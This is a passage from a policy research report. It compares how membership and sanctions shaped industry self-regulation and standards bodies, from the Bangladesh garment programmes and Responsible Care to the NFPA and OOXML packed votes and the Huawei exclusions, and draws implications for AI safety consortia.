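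Neither side has published figures that would settle the matter. After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the European Commission ensures that the standard-setting process is transparent and inclusive. In its response, the Commission said it had told the group in August 2025 that the responsible department held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission does require CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part.

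The number of participants on a committee is also an imperfect measure of voting power, because national standards bodies cast the formal votes on a European standard. Individual experts have the most influence in the working groups, where they draft the text and seek consensus.

### Cost, time and access

Participants describe problems that a head count misses. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a participant must first pay to join a national standards body and then ask for a place in its delegation. A multinational can do this in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries voicing similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Packed votes in other industries have worked similarly.

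Participation also takes time. JTC 21 has five working groups and several dozen projects, so a company with four experts can follow far more of the work than a charity with one. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports a new calendar that puts strict time limits on resolving comments. Short deadlines help get the standards published, but they favour organisations with staff to spare.

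Confidentiality rules make it harder to find allies. A participant from a non-profit said the rules were so broad that participants could not even discuss who was on the committee. Outsiders get one formal opportunity to comment, during the public enquiry on a draft. ETUC explains that any stakeholder from a country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC may comment then without joining a national body. If Büthe and Mattli are right about timing, comments on a draft will change less than a proposal made at the start.

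Corporate Europe Observatory chose whom to interview, and several of the people it quotes were already critics of the process. But JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit participants, even when the non-profits mobilise everything they can.

### The international committee

JTC 21 also relies on work from SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, and the American one, ANSI, runs the secretariat. ISO publishes a list of the member countries, but the list does not show who employs the experts each country sends, so it cannot be used for a count like the one for JTC 21.

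Experts join both SC 42 and JTC 21 through national bodies, but an American company's employee may sit in a German or Irish delegation. One JTC 21 participant described attending meetings as the only European in the room. Counting participation in SC 42 by country would therefore be a poor measure of how much of the work the largest AI companies do. Alshadafan's findings on the IEC also cover participation by countries, not companies.

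### From seats to wording

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, describes how a company's presence in a working group could influence a standard's text. The group often starts with a blank page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a draft. The closer the final standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Hallensleben says that many participants prefer standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements, and that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones.

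These are informed accounts of what companies want and how they pursue it, but they do not identify a clause that would have been stricter if the committee had had different members. To find one, a researcher would need successive drafts, the comments on each, and the commenters' employers. Simcoe's study was possible because the IETF puts its drafts and mailing lists online, but JTC 21 keeps its working documents and minutes private.

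Even if companies get their preferred wording into a standard, the European Commission can refuse to give the standard legal effect if it falls short of the AI Act. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, without a vote or a role in drafting, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. The Commission says, however, that it may not interfere with the technical content once a standard meets the legal requirements. Where the Act asks only that a risk be "acceptable", the committee therefore has considerable room to decide what the word means.

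## Safety and environmental programmes with different members compared

Bangladesh's garment industry offers something close to an experiment on membership. In 2013, two groups of clothing companies responded to the same disaster by setting up factory-safety programmes within two months of each other. Trade unions helped govern one programme but had only an advisory role in the other.

### The Accord and the Alliance

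The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 workers. Large cracks had appeared the day before. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but the garment factories kept working. Shortly before the collapse, auditors had checked two of those factories against an industry code.

In May 2013, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord for Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Gap, Walmart and other mostly American companies would not accept its legally binding terms, and in July they launched a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) compares the two programmes using 69 interviews, visits to four factories and public documents.

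| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Over 200 brands from 20 countries, two global union federations, several Bangladeshi unions | 29 brands, all but one from North America |
| Governing body | Three brand and three union representatives, with a chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO) | Four brand representatives, three outside experts, an independent chair and, until July 2015, the head of the local manufacturers' association |
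| Binding terms | Fees, steady orders from Bangladesh for two years, arbitration that courts in a brand's home country can enforce | Fees, for at least two years |
| Disclosure | Inspection reports online | Inspection reports online |
| Factories covered, October 2016 | 1,646 | 770, about half of them shared with the Accord |
| Factories cut off, September 2016 | 41 | 97 |

The difference in membership had little effect on the engineering rules. Brands from both programmes often bought from the same factories, and it was impractical for those factories to rebuild to two different codes. With the ILO's help, the programmes agreed on common structural, fire and electrical standards based on Bangladesh's national building code. They also used the same report template and accepted each other's inspections of shared factories.

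The rules about workers differed more. The Accord protected anyone who refused to enter a building they believed to be unsafe, while the Alliance protected them only when there was "an imminent and serious danger" to their life. A factory that punished workers for raising safety concerns could no longer supply any Accord brand. The Alliance declared such a factory in breach but let each brand decide whether to keep buying from it.

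For its first nine months, the Alliance had no clause against reprisals. It added one after its labour committee requested it, so even advisory seats had some effect. The unions behind the Accord expected their affiliates to refuse seats on that committee, and the Alliance drew some of its legitimacy from unions in a rival Marxist-Leninist federation.

### Enforcement with and without unions

The Accord's unions could also file complaints. By October 2016, unions had filed 24 of the 67 complaints the Accord had received. At one Dhaka factory, union members reported that the building was overloaded, and managers forced nine workers to resign. The factory took them back and paid their lost wages after the Accord ordered it to. The owner of another factory closed it instead of reinstating 48 workers. The Accord had excluded local employers, so neither owner was a member, but each had to weigh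 complying against losing more than 200 potential customers.

The Alliance set up a free telephone line, which took 98,580 calls in a little over two years. About a fifth of the issues reported concerned safety, including locked fire exits and cracked walls. The line could reach workers who had no union, which was nearly all of them. At the time of the disaster, only 65 of about 1,500 Accord factories and 21 of 598 Alliance factories had a registered union.

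The company-led Alliance was also quicker to compensate workers when an unsafe factory closed. It paid two months' wages from its own fund, often within days, and left employers to pay another two. The Accord insisted that employers pay everything, which required negotiation. Of eight Accord factories that shut, workers received the full amount at one and part of it at three, while the other four cases were unresolved when Donaghey and Reinecke wrote. Some trade unionists, including signatories of the Accord, preferred the Alliance's speed.

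It is hard to tell which programme made buildings safer. By late 2016 the Alliance had cut off about 13% of its factories, and the Accord, in which unions had votes, about 2.5%. A low rate could mean that most factories finished their repairs or that the programme was lenient. Donaghey and Reinecke think the best evidence of success is that Bangladesh's garment factories had had no further major accident by the time they wrote. Both programmes may have contributed to that, and half of the Alliance's factories belonged to both.

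The selection effect is also large. Companies that refused binding arbitration would probably have written weaker protections for workers whoever sat on their board. The Alliance's brands also came from different countries, were far fewer and could copy an existing programme. Donaghey and Reinecke made no statistical correction for these differences, and could hardly have done so with only two programmes. Their interviews do show how union seats mattered. Union representatives raised awkward subjects, such as who should pay for repairs, and took up complaints that might otherwise not have been pursued.

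### A rival norm that copied the stricter one

Donaghey and Reinecke describe a "levelling up" between the two programmes, although the Alliance might have been expected to weaken the Accord, as an industry label can do to a rival in Fischer and Lyon's model. The Alliance adopted the specialised inspections and public reports that the Accord had already promised. American students protested against Alliance brands for giving workers no representation, and the Alliance's labour committee was partly a response to such criticism. In Bangladesh, critics attacked the Accord for excluding employers. The Accord began meeting the manufacturers' association twice a year but did not give the association a seat.

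Donaghey and Reinecke think this happens only if a strict programme that includes labour already exists and outsiders keep comparing the two programmes. If the lenient programme had come first, the pressure might have been to lower standards instead. The programmes also shared factories, which probably helped by giving both a practical reason to agree on one building standard.

The Alliance was a clear improvement if its 29 brands would otherwise have gone back to ordinary audits. But if public pressure would eventually have pushed them into the Accord, the Alliance let them avoid arbitration and a promise to keep buying from Bangladesh.

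### Who joined Responsible Care

Researchers have data on thousands of plants in the American chemical industry. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and the public blamed the whole industry. Jennifer Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people see as unsafe or untrustworthy, so comparing industries with and without such codes would be misleading.

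Every member of the association had to adopt six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes required firms to reduce waste but did not say by how much. Firms assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. The association could revoke a firm's membership but had never done so for poor performance. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

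King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their emissions, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

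In 1990, 130 of the firms were members. Large firms, well-known firms and those that made mostly chemicals were more likely to belong, and all of these had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also tended to emit more than similar firms and to work in dirtier branches of the industry. King and Lenox suggest that membership was a kind of insurance for such firms, because after an accident they could point to the programme as evidence that they had not been careless.

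The selection effect here is the opposite of the one at the Frontier Model Forum, so a simple comparison would tend to understate Responsible Care's effect on its members' emissions.

King and Lenox found that dirty firms did not rush to join Responsible Care after 1990, and clean ones did not leave in large numbers. Weak sanctions therefore do not necessarily make a programme unravel. A real risk of expulsion might have kept the dirtier firms out, but no firm faced that risk, so the case cannot test this.

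### Members' emissions

King and Lenox then found that members' scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than non-members' did, after controlling for size, starting emissions and other measured traits. The gap is modest, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes.

Members and non-members may also differ in ways that nobody measured. To account for this, King and Lenox compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This controls for any fixed trait of a firm, but it relies only on firms that changed status, and few did. It therefore provides no good evidence of harm and no evidence of a benefit.

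Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the period. Non-members' annual rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher in 1990–96 than in 1987–89, while members' was only 2 points higher. Measured plant by plant, the increases were 13 and 6 points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the attention of campaigners and regulators towards firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's effect on the whole industry.

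Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used instrumental variables to address selection. An instrumental variable affects whether a firm joins but has no other effect on the outcome. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can use pollution at such plants to estimate the effect of membership itself.

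The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to its plants in Louisiana. That would make membership look better than it was, yet in the final version of the study, published in 2013, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of progress.

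The size of that increase is uncertain. An earlier draft, based on 2,735 plants, found no overall effect in most versions of the analysis and a 7–9% rise in pollution per employee in several others. Neither the draft nor the later version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

### Members' accidents

The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital.

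Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants, compared with 1.12 per 100 other plants. Members may have run more dangerous plants to begin with, so the researchers again used an instrument. It relies on a federal law that forces firms to cut one group of air pollutants whether they join or not. Joining requires little extra of a firm that emits mostly those pollutants, and the equipment that captures them at the chimney does not prevent explosions or falls.

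With this correction, membership appeared to prevent most accidents. The table gives the model's predicted number of accidents per year for every 100 member plants.

| Type of accident | Without membership | With membership | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Linked to chemical processes or to breaches of rules that the codes cover | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

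These numbers may be unreliable. The model predicts 6.70 accidents in the second row and 4.31 in the first, which is impossible because the second row is a subset of the first. The estimates in those two rows are significant only at the 10% level, and the one for fatal accidents could easily be due to chance. The whole sample contained only 304 accidents.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried matching, which compares each member plant with non-member plants that look similar in the data. They estimated that membership led to 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, roughly 30% below what members would otherwise have had. Matching cannot correct for differences the data missed, so if members' plants were more dangerous in those ways, 0.66 is too low. A moderate reduction in accidents seems more likely than either a 69% cut or none.

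### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to differences in what each improvement costs a firm and who benefits. An accident destroys equipment, raises insurance costs and exposes the firm to lawsuits. Preventing one may take little more than attention from senior managers, and workers have a strong reason to help. Cutting pollution often means buying equipment or redesigning a process, and firms gained little from it because no law limited several of the chemicals involved.

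Under Responsible Care, chief executives signed yearly reports and answered to their peers at regional meetings, and plants audited themselves. This kind of pressure can make managers notice a hazard they would want to fix anyway, but it is much weaker when the firm already knows about the hazard and prefers not to pay to fix it.

Differences in measurement may explain part of the gap. Plants estimate their own emissions, and members may have reported theirs more fully, which would make members appear to pollute more. Accidents that cause a death or three hospital admissions are harder to overlook.

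If the cost-benefit explanation is right, an AI consortium without sanctions should do better on norms that protect its members than on norms that mainly benefit others. Developers lose a great deal if somebody steals a model, so shared security advice may be enough to change what they do. Delaying a release to test for harm to strangers is more like pollution control, because the developer pays for the delay and others benefit.

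A programme can also benefit its members without improving safety. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical firm's accident did more damage to other firms after a major crisis, and that this damage decreased once the industry had formed a new self-regulatory body. King and Lenox had already warned that a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's image instead of reducing its emissions.

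From 2005, Responsible Care required every participant to obtain certification from an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The estimates for 1988–2001 therefore describe the programme before it required outside checks. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's research with Lenox contributed directly to improving the programme.

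### Competing forest labels

Forest certification has had rival labels for decades. Environmental groups helped to found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which has ten international principles that regional bodies turn into detailed rules. The American Forest and Paper Association, a trade body, then created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). Like the Alliance, the SFI was an industry's response to a programme in which the industry's critics had votes.

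The Sustainable Forestry Initiative's *Growing Stronger Together* reports that the area certified under its industry label grew from 700,000 acres in 1998 to 154 million in 2008. But landowners choose their label, and presumably favour the one closest to what they already do, so growth in certified area is little evidence that anyone manages a forest differently.

SFI also came to resemble its rival, FSC, which divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers. By 2015 SFI's board had the same three chambers, with equal representation, according to the Sustainable Forestry Initiative's *2015 Progress Report* (2015). An external panel praised the changes that SFI was making to its standard in 2008. This is some evidence that competition raised requirements, but it comes from SFI's own publications, and SFI could have changed its board without making its logging rules stricter.

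Research on sustainability labels in general also provides contrary evidence. *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (Van der Ven, 2022) cites earlier work in which deadlock between environmental and industry groups led to stricter procedural requirements but weaker substantive ones. For example, a label might require more documents and consultation while allowing more felling near rivers. Counting requirements would make such a standard appear stricter.

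Van der Ven also examined 7,945 public comments on eight standards covering products such as farmed fish, cotton and jewellery, but not timber. Industry wrote roughly two-thirds of the signed comments. Two graduate assistants classified each comment by its aim and checked whether the next version of the standard adopted it.

| Aim of comment | Comments | Led to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the standard | 845 | 28% |
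| Clarify it | 1,799 | 14% |
| Strengthen it | 519 | 8% |

After van der Ven controlled for who had written a comment, the odds of a change were about eight times higher if the comment asked for weaker rules. But industry's comments were less likely to succeed overall than other people's, and small firms' were more likely. The content of a comment mattered more than its author. A plausible reason for the success of weakening comments is that the bodies behind these labels need producers to sign up, and many earn fees when they do. A consortium could therefore weaken its norms even if it consulted widely and most of the commenters were from outside industry.

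Several things limit this result. One standard, for farms and cattle, supplied 86% of the comments. A change that matches a comment was not necessarily caused by it, and some drafts may have been too strict to work. The data also cover only people who chose to comment, and companies may have settled the most important points in private before the draft appeared. The study did not compare labels with and without rivals, so it cannot show the effect of competition.

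The forestry evidence shows that an industry label greatly increased coverage and copied some of its rival's structure, but its effect on strictness is unsettled. The Bangladeshi case had two advantages over forestry: the programmes shared factories and agreed on one technical standard.

### A programme that every operator joined

Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote a detailed study of INPO, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

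When every firm joins a programme, there is no selection among firms, but there are also no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that programmes in concentrated industries usually take in almost every firm at the same time, which makes their effects hard to identify. Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret, because regulation changed after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Rees therefore based his judgement on following how INPO worked, without a control group.

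INPO puts pressure on its members in three ways. First, its teams inspect and grade plants, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. King and Lenox point out that exposing a poor performer to other chief executives causes embarrassment even in private. Peer ranking is easier in an industry with few companies, where everyone knows whose plant ranked last.

Second, the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs money. The insurer has its own reason to act on the grades because it pays when a plant is damaged.

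The third source of pressure is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can close a plant. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". INPO therefore did not need to expel a member that ignored it.

Responsible Care had meetings of chief executives but none of the rest in its first decade. King and Lenox infer that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in protecting it. They present this as a hypothesis, since it rests on a comparison of two industries that differ in other ways. There were fewer nuclear operators than chemical firms, and government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less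 likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival. An AI consortium could copy INPO's inspections and grades, but its members would still compete for the same customers.

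## Case reports of packed votes and excluded firms

Standards bodies have occasionally changed a decision because new members arrived just before a vote, and some have shut out a firm that then helped write a competing standard. Detailed reports of such cases can tie a change of membership to a particular decision, which statistical studies rarely can. But case reports can't show how often such things happen, because cases become famous when they end in a lawsuit, a scandal or a rival standard, while packed votes that nobody noticed and excluded firms that quietly complied leave few records.

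### Steel makers and plastic conduit

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) is a private American body that publishes the National Electrical Code, which sets rules for wiring buildings. The best account of its most famous vote is the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). NFPA had more than 31,500 members, from industry, labour, universities, insurers, fire services and government. Many state and local governments adopted the Code into law with little or no change. Testing laboratories, insurers and contractors also relied on it, so a product outside the Code was hard to sell even where no law banned it.

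The Code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. In 1980, a company called Indian Head began offering plastic conduit made of polyvinyl chloride. The company claimed that plastic conduit bent more easily, cost less to install and was less prone to short circuits. But there were also scientific grounds for concern that it might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

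One of NFPA's professional panels approved Indian Head's proposal to add plastic conduit to the 1981 Code. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members present at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against the proposal.

Together, the steel interests recruited 230 people and paid over $100,000 for their membership, registration and attendance. Allied alone supplied 155 of the recruits, including employees of divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a national sales director. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. Few had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke.

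The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other members supported it by 390 to 164, or about 70%. With five fewer recruits, it would have passed. Few other cases link a change in membership so directly to a change in a norm.

The steel makers' victory only delayed the approval of plastic conduit, by three years for low buildings and six for taller ones. NFPA approved it for buildings of less than three storeys in the 1984 Code and for all buildings in the 1987 Code.

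It is unclear whether the packed vote made buildings more or less safe. Excluding a material that might release toxic fumes is the stricter choice, and the later rule limiting the material to low buildings is consistent with a concern about high-rise fires. Members with a commercial stake can therefore push for stricter safety norms, as well as looser ones, when a strict rule hurts their competitors more than themselves. A leading AI developer might similarly favour an expensive test that it already runs and a smaller rival cannot afford.

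### What the courts decided

Indian Head appealed to NFPA's board, which concluded that the steel group had circumvented the association's rules without violating them. The company then sued Allied under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

The jury found that Allied had broken none of NFPA's rules and had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. But it found that Allied had "subverted" the consensus process, had harmed competition, and could have expressed its opposition in a less restrictive way. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million for lost profits, which antitrust law triples.

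Allied argued that it was immune. Under a doctrine named after the 1961 *Noerr* case, American companies may lobby the government together, even to hurt a competitor. Allied said that influencing the Code was a form of lobbying because so many governments copied it. The trial judge agreed and overturned the verdict, but an appeals court reversed that decision.

The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Indian Head by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that NFPA had no official authority, even though many governments copied its work, and that some voters had a financial interest in restricting competition. Private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and the process has safeguards against biased members. Allied could not defend itself merely by showing that it had followed the rules, because they lacked such safeguards.

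The decision was narrow. It denied immunity to a party that had an economic interest in a standard and decision-making power over it within an association of market participants. It also covered only the harm that exclusion from the Code caused directly in the market, since the jury had awarded nothing for harm caused by laws that adopted the Code. The majority called the case "close to the line" and did not rule on whether Allied's conduct violated antitrust law. The two dissenting judges objected that people who help write safety codes would now face antitrust liability if their efforts unreasonably restricted competition.

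Companies may still present accurate evidence against a competitor's product to a standards body and lobby governments together. Several AI developers could therefore jointly ask a legislature for a rule that hurts a rival. But if they packed a consortium with their own employees to pass the same rule, they might have to pay damages, even if they thought the rival's models were dangerous.

### Twenty-three new members in Sweden

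In August 2007, a working group at the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) had to decide whether Sweden should support Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, as an ISO standard. A competing format, the Open Document Format, was already a standard. Any organisation could join the working group for 17,000 kronor, then about $2,500, according to Krantz, a Swedish critic of the vote.

McNevin (2007), in *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote*, reported that the number of voting members grew from 9 to 34 in the two weeks before the decision. Twenty-three companies joined, all certified Microsoft partners, and all voted in favour. Six of the original members were against and three abstained. The reported total is inconsistent, since 9 and 23 make 32, not 34, but the figures imply that newcomers supplied every vote in favour. *Allegations of Microsoft Influencing Vote on OpenXML in Sweden* (Linux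 Pro Magazine, 2007) reports that a campaign group counted about 20 Microsoft partners among the 23 and said that none of the newcomers had attended an earlier session.

If each of the 23 companies paid the fee, they spent about $58,000 in total. Microsoft employees may have offered some of them help. The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) reported an offer of "market assistance" to companies that pledged to vote for the format. Microsoft acknowledged in *Open XML* that an employee had emailed two partners, asking them to take part and mentioning marketing activities and extra support. The company said that the employee withdrew the email within hours and that the email had no effect on the vote.

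Microsoft also said that IBM had urged many of the same companies to join and vote no, that Google had joined late, and that the rules allowed late entry. Both sides may well have recruited, but the reported result suggests that Microsoft's side recruited far more successfully.

SIS's board annulled the vote within days because of a procedural error, not because 23 companies had joined just before it. According to a translation of its statement in Schestowitz's *This Just in* (2007), the board had information that one participant had cast more than the one vote allowed. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) noted that the error might have nothing to do with the email to partners. There was no time for a second vote, so Sweden abstained at ISO.

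Sweden had only one of roughly 100 national votes. *Office XML Loses Initial ISO Vote* (Helm, 2007) reports that the format failed to win approval in early September. ISO's members approved a revised version the following year.

NFPA and SIS both let almost anyone join and vote immediately. Closed entry criteria like the Frontier Model Forum's would stop this kind of packing, but they also keep out the public. A consortium could instead make new members wait several months before voting, which would keep membership open and make last-minute recruitment useless. A limit on each interest group's share of votes would help only if someone recognised that a software company's resellers might share its interests.

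### Safety seals and refusals to deal

A safety norm can also harm a competitor when a consortium's members refuse to do business with anyone who lacks its approval. In the leading American case, the American Gas Association tested gas burners for safety, utility and durability, and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. The Radiant Burner, a ceramic gas burner, did not get the seal. Whittemore recounts in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas & Coke Co* that gas distributors in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal.

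The company sued the association and ten of its members. It alleged that the tests were not objective and that some of its competitors influenced them, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co* (1961). Lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court allowed it to proceed. The Court considered only whether the complaint described an antitrust violation, not whether the tests were biased or the burner was safe.

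The refusal to supply gas made the seal much more powerful, because even customers who doubted the association's judgement could not use the burner where those distributors controlled the supply. In *Allied Tube*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited the earlier case for the principle that joint efforts to enforce a private standard face stricter scrutiny than an agreement on what the standard should be.

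Antitrust law does not prohibit every exclusion. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal. The Court said an expulsion could be treated that way only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competition.

For an AI consortium, the legal risk therefore depends mostly on what an outsider loses. A developer that a consortium turns away can still train and sell its models. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum and rent out much of the computing power that other developers use. If they agreed to deny computing power to any developer without the Forum's approval, the arrangement would closely resemble the one Radiant Burners alleged. The Forum's published criteria do not call for such an agreement.

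This limits how far a consortium can pressure outsiders to comply by putting them at a disadvantage. Competitors who jointly impose that disadvantage risk an antitrust suit, while an insurer or customer that independently avoids careless developers takes much less legal risk. A consortium that wants its approval to matter should at least use published, objective tests and keep applicants' competitors out of the decision. These cases apply American law, and a consortium with members elsewhere must also obey other countries' competition rules.

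### Huawei and the 2019 trade restrictions

Governments can also force a consortium to exclude a firm. On 16 May 2019, the US Department of Commerce put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on its Entity List along with 68 affiliates. Anyone sending them American goods, software or technical information covered by US export rules now needed a licence. The restrictions affected standards work because even an email or a conversation could count as an export, as IEEE (2019) explained to its members.

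Several bodies restricted Huawei over the next few months, but most of those that acted in May soon changed course.

| Body | Field | Action in 2019 | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi Alliance | Wireless networks | Restricted Huawei's membership | Until about 29 May |
| SD Association | Memory cards | "Temporarily modified" its membership | Until about 29 May |
| Bluetooth Special Interest Group | Short-range wireless | Removed it from the member list | About a week |
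| JEDEC | Memory chips | None; Huawei withdrew voluntarily | Huawei soon returned |
| IEEE | Engineering research and standards | Barred its staff from reviewing and editing papers | Until 2 June |
| FIRST | Response to security incidents | Suspended it in September | Described as temporary |
| ONVIF | Video surveillance | Suspended it in September | As long as the sanctions last |

Android Authority's *HUAWEI pushed out of Wi-Fi Alliance* (2019) and *HUAWEI was reinstated in the SD Association* (2019) reported the first two reversals, and YugaTech reported those involving Bluetooth and JEDEC. Huawei could still use the technologies and comply with existing standards while it was excluded, but exclusion "silenced its voice" in developing future standards, according to ChannelNews' *Huawei Forced To Modify Membership*.

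IEEE, the engineering body whose committees write the standard behind Wi-Fi, lifted its restriction on Huawei employees under pressure. Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees* reports that the China Computer Federation said it would suspend all dealings with IEEE, which then sought clarification from Washington and lifted the restriction. IEEE said it had originally been cautious to protect its volunteers and members. The legal clarification and the threatened loss of Chinese partners may both have contributed to the decision.

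The revised guidance relied heavily on an exemption in export rules for information shared at conferences and meetings open to the interested public, so Huawei's employees could attend and speak at them. They could also vote in meetings on IEEE's governance. The exemption did not clearly cover private technical discussions, and IEEE told its members to ask their own lawyers about those.

A safety consortium may find it harder to use such an exemption. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, brings together teams that deal with cyber attacks. It suspended Huawei on legal advice, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*, although its executive director said everyone should try to limit the effect of sanctions on such teams. An AI consortium that shares confidential reports of dangerous abilities would face a similar problem if a member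 were on the Entity List. It could publish a testing method, but publishing the details of an unfixed weakness could help attackers.

ONVIF, whose standards let surveillance equipment from different makers work together, told its members in September 2019 that it had suspended Huawei. Security Today's *ONVIF Suspends Huawei* (2019) called this effectively an expulsion for as long as US sanctions remained. The same restrictions led to outcomes ranging from a few days of reduced membership to an open-ended suspension.

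### How US rules came to allow standards work

The US government began making exceptions almost immediately. On 22 May 2019 it issued a temporary licence that, among other things, let American companies help develop 5G mobile standards at recognised bodies where Huawei also took part. In June 2020, when the licence was about to expire, the government published a rule permitting some technology transfers to Huawei within standards organisations. Technology and telecommunications companies had asked for such a rule, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020).

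That rule only partly solved the problem. American companies told the government that the rule's definitions still discouraged them from taking part. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which administers the export controls, acknowledged that companies had stopped sharing information in international bodies because firms on the Entity List were present. Standards bodies also came to see the United States as a less attractive place to meet.

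A second rule, in September 2022, covered more kinds of standards work and more of the listed organisations. But it left out organisations listed under certain other provisions, and the government had added over 400 of these since the 2020 rule. A third rule closed this gap in July 2024. According to Mondaq, the export rules no longer apply to the release of certain technology and software for a standard that its developers have published or intend to publish.

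The export restrictions targeted a few listed firms but also led some American companies to withdraw from standards work. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that losing American participation was a much greater security risk than sharing low-level technology with the listed firms. It also warned that American withdrawal encouraged foreign companies to develop and promote their own standards. Its evidence came partly from companies that wanted looser rules, and it did not count the withdrawals, but it had little reason to exaggerate the damage done by controls it administers.

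Huawei may also have kept some influence through Futurewei, its American research arm. In a 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP alleged that Futurewei advanced Huawei's aims in standards bodies while presenting itself as independent. The committee was investigating the company and based the allegation on public reporting. If the allegation is right, official membership lists can be a poor guide to who has influence.

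### SparkLink, a rival to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi

Huawei's main response in short-range wireless was SparkLink, a new technology also called NearLink. One version competes with Wi-Fi, and the other is a low-energy alternative to Bluetooth for products such as earphones, keyboards and digital car keys. *As the Short-Range Wireless Evolution Continues* (Zignani, 2026) traces SparkLink to the sanctions and expulsions of 2019. All About Industries gives a similar explanation. TechSpot writes that Huawei started several alternative standards before the older bodies readmitted it, and that only SparkLink seems to have caught on.

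Huawei and its allies founded the SparkLink Alliance in September 2020, about 16 months after the trade restrictions. It began with 80 members and has since grown to more than 1,200. They include the telecommunications company China Mobile and Chinese standards and research institutes, according to SESEC's *China Develops Domestic Short-Range Wireless Communication Standards*. The alliance published its first standard in November 2022. In May 2025 the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, included the technology in a global standard for wireless access.

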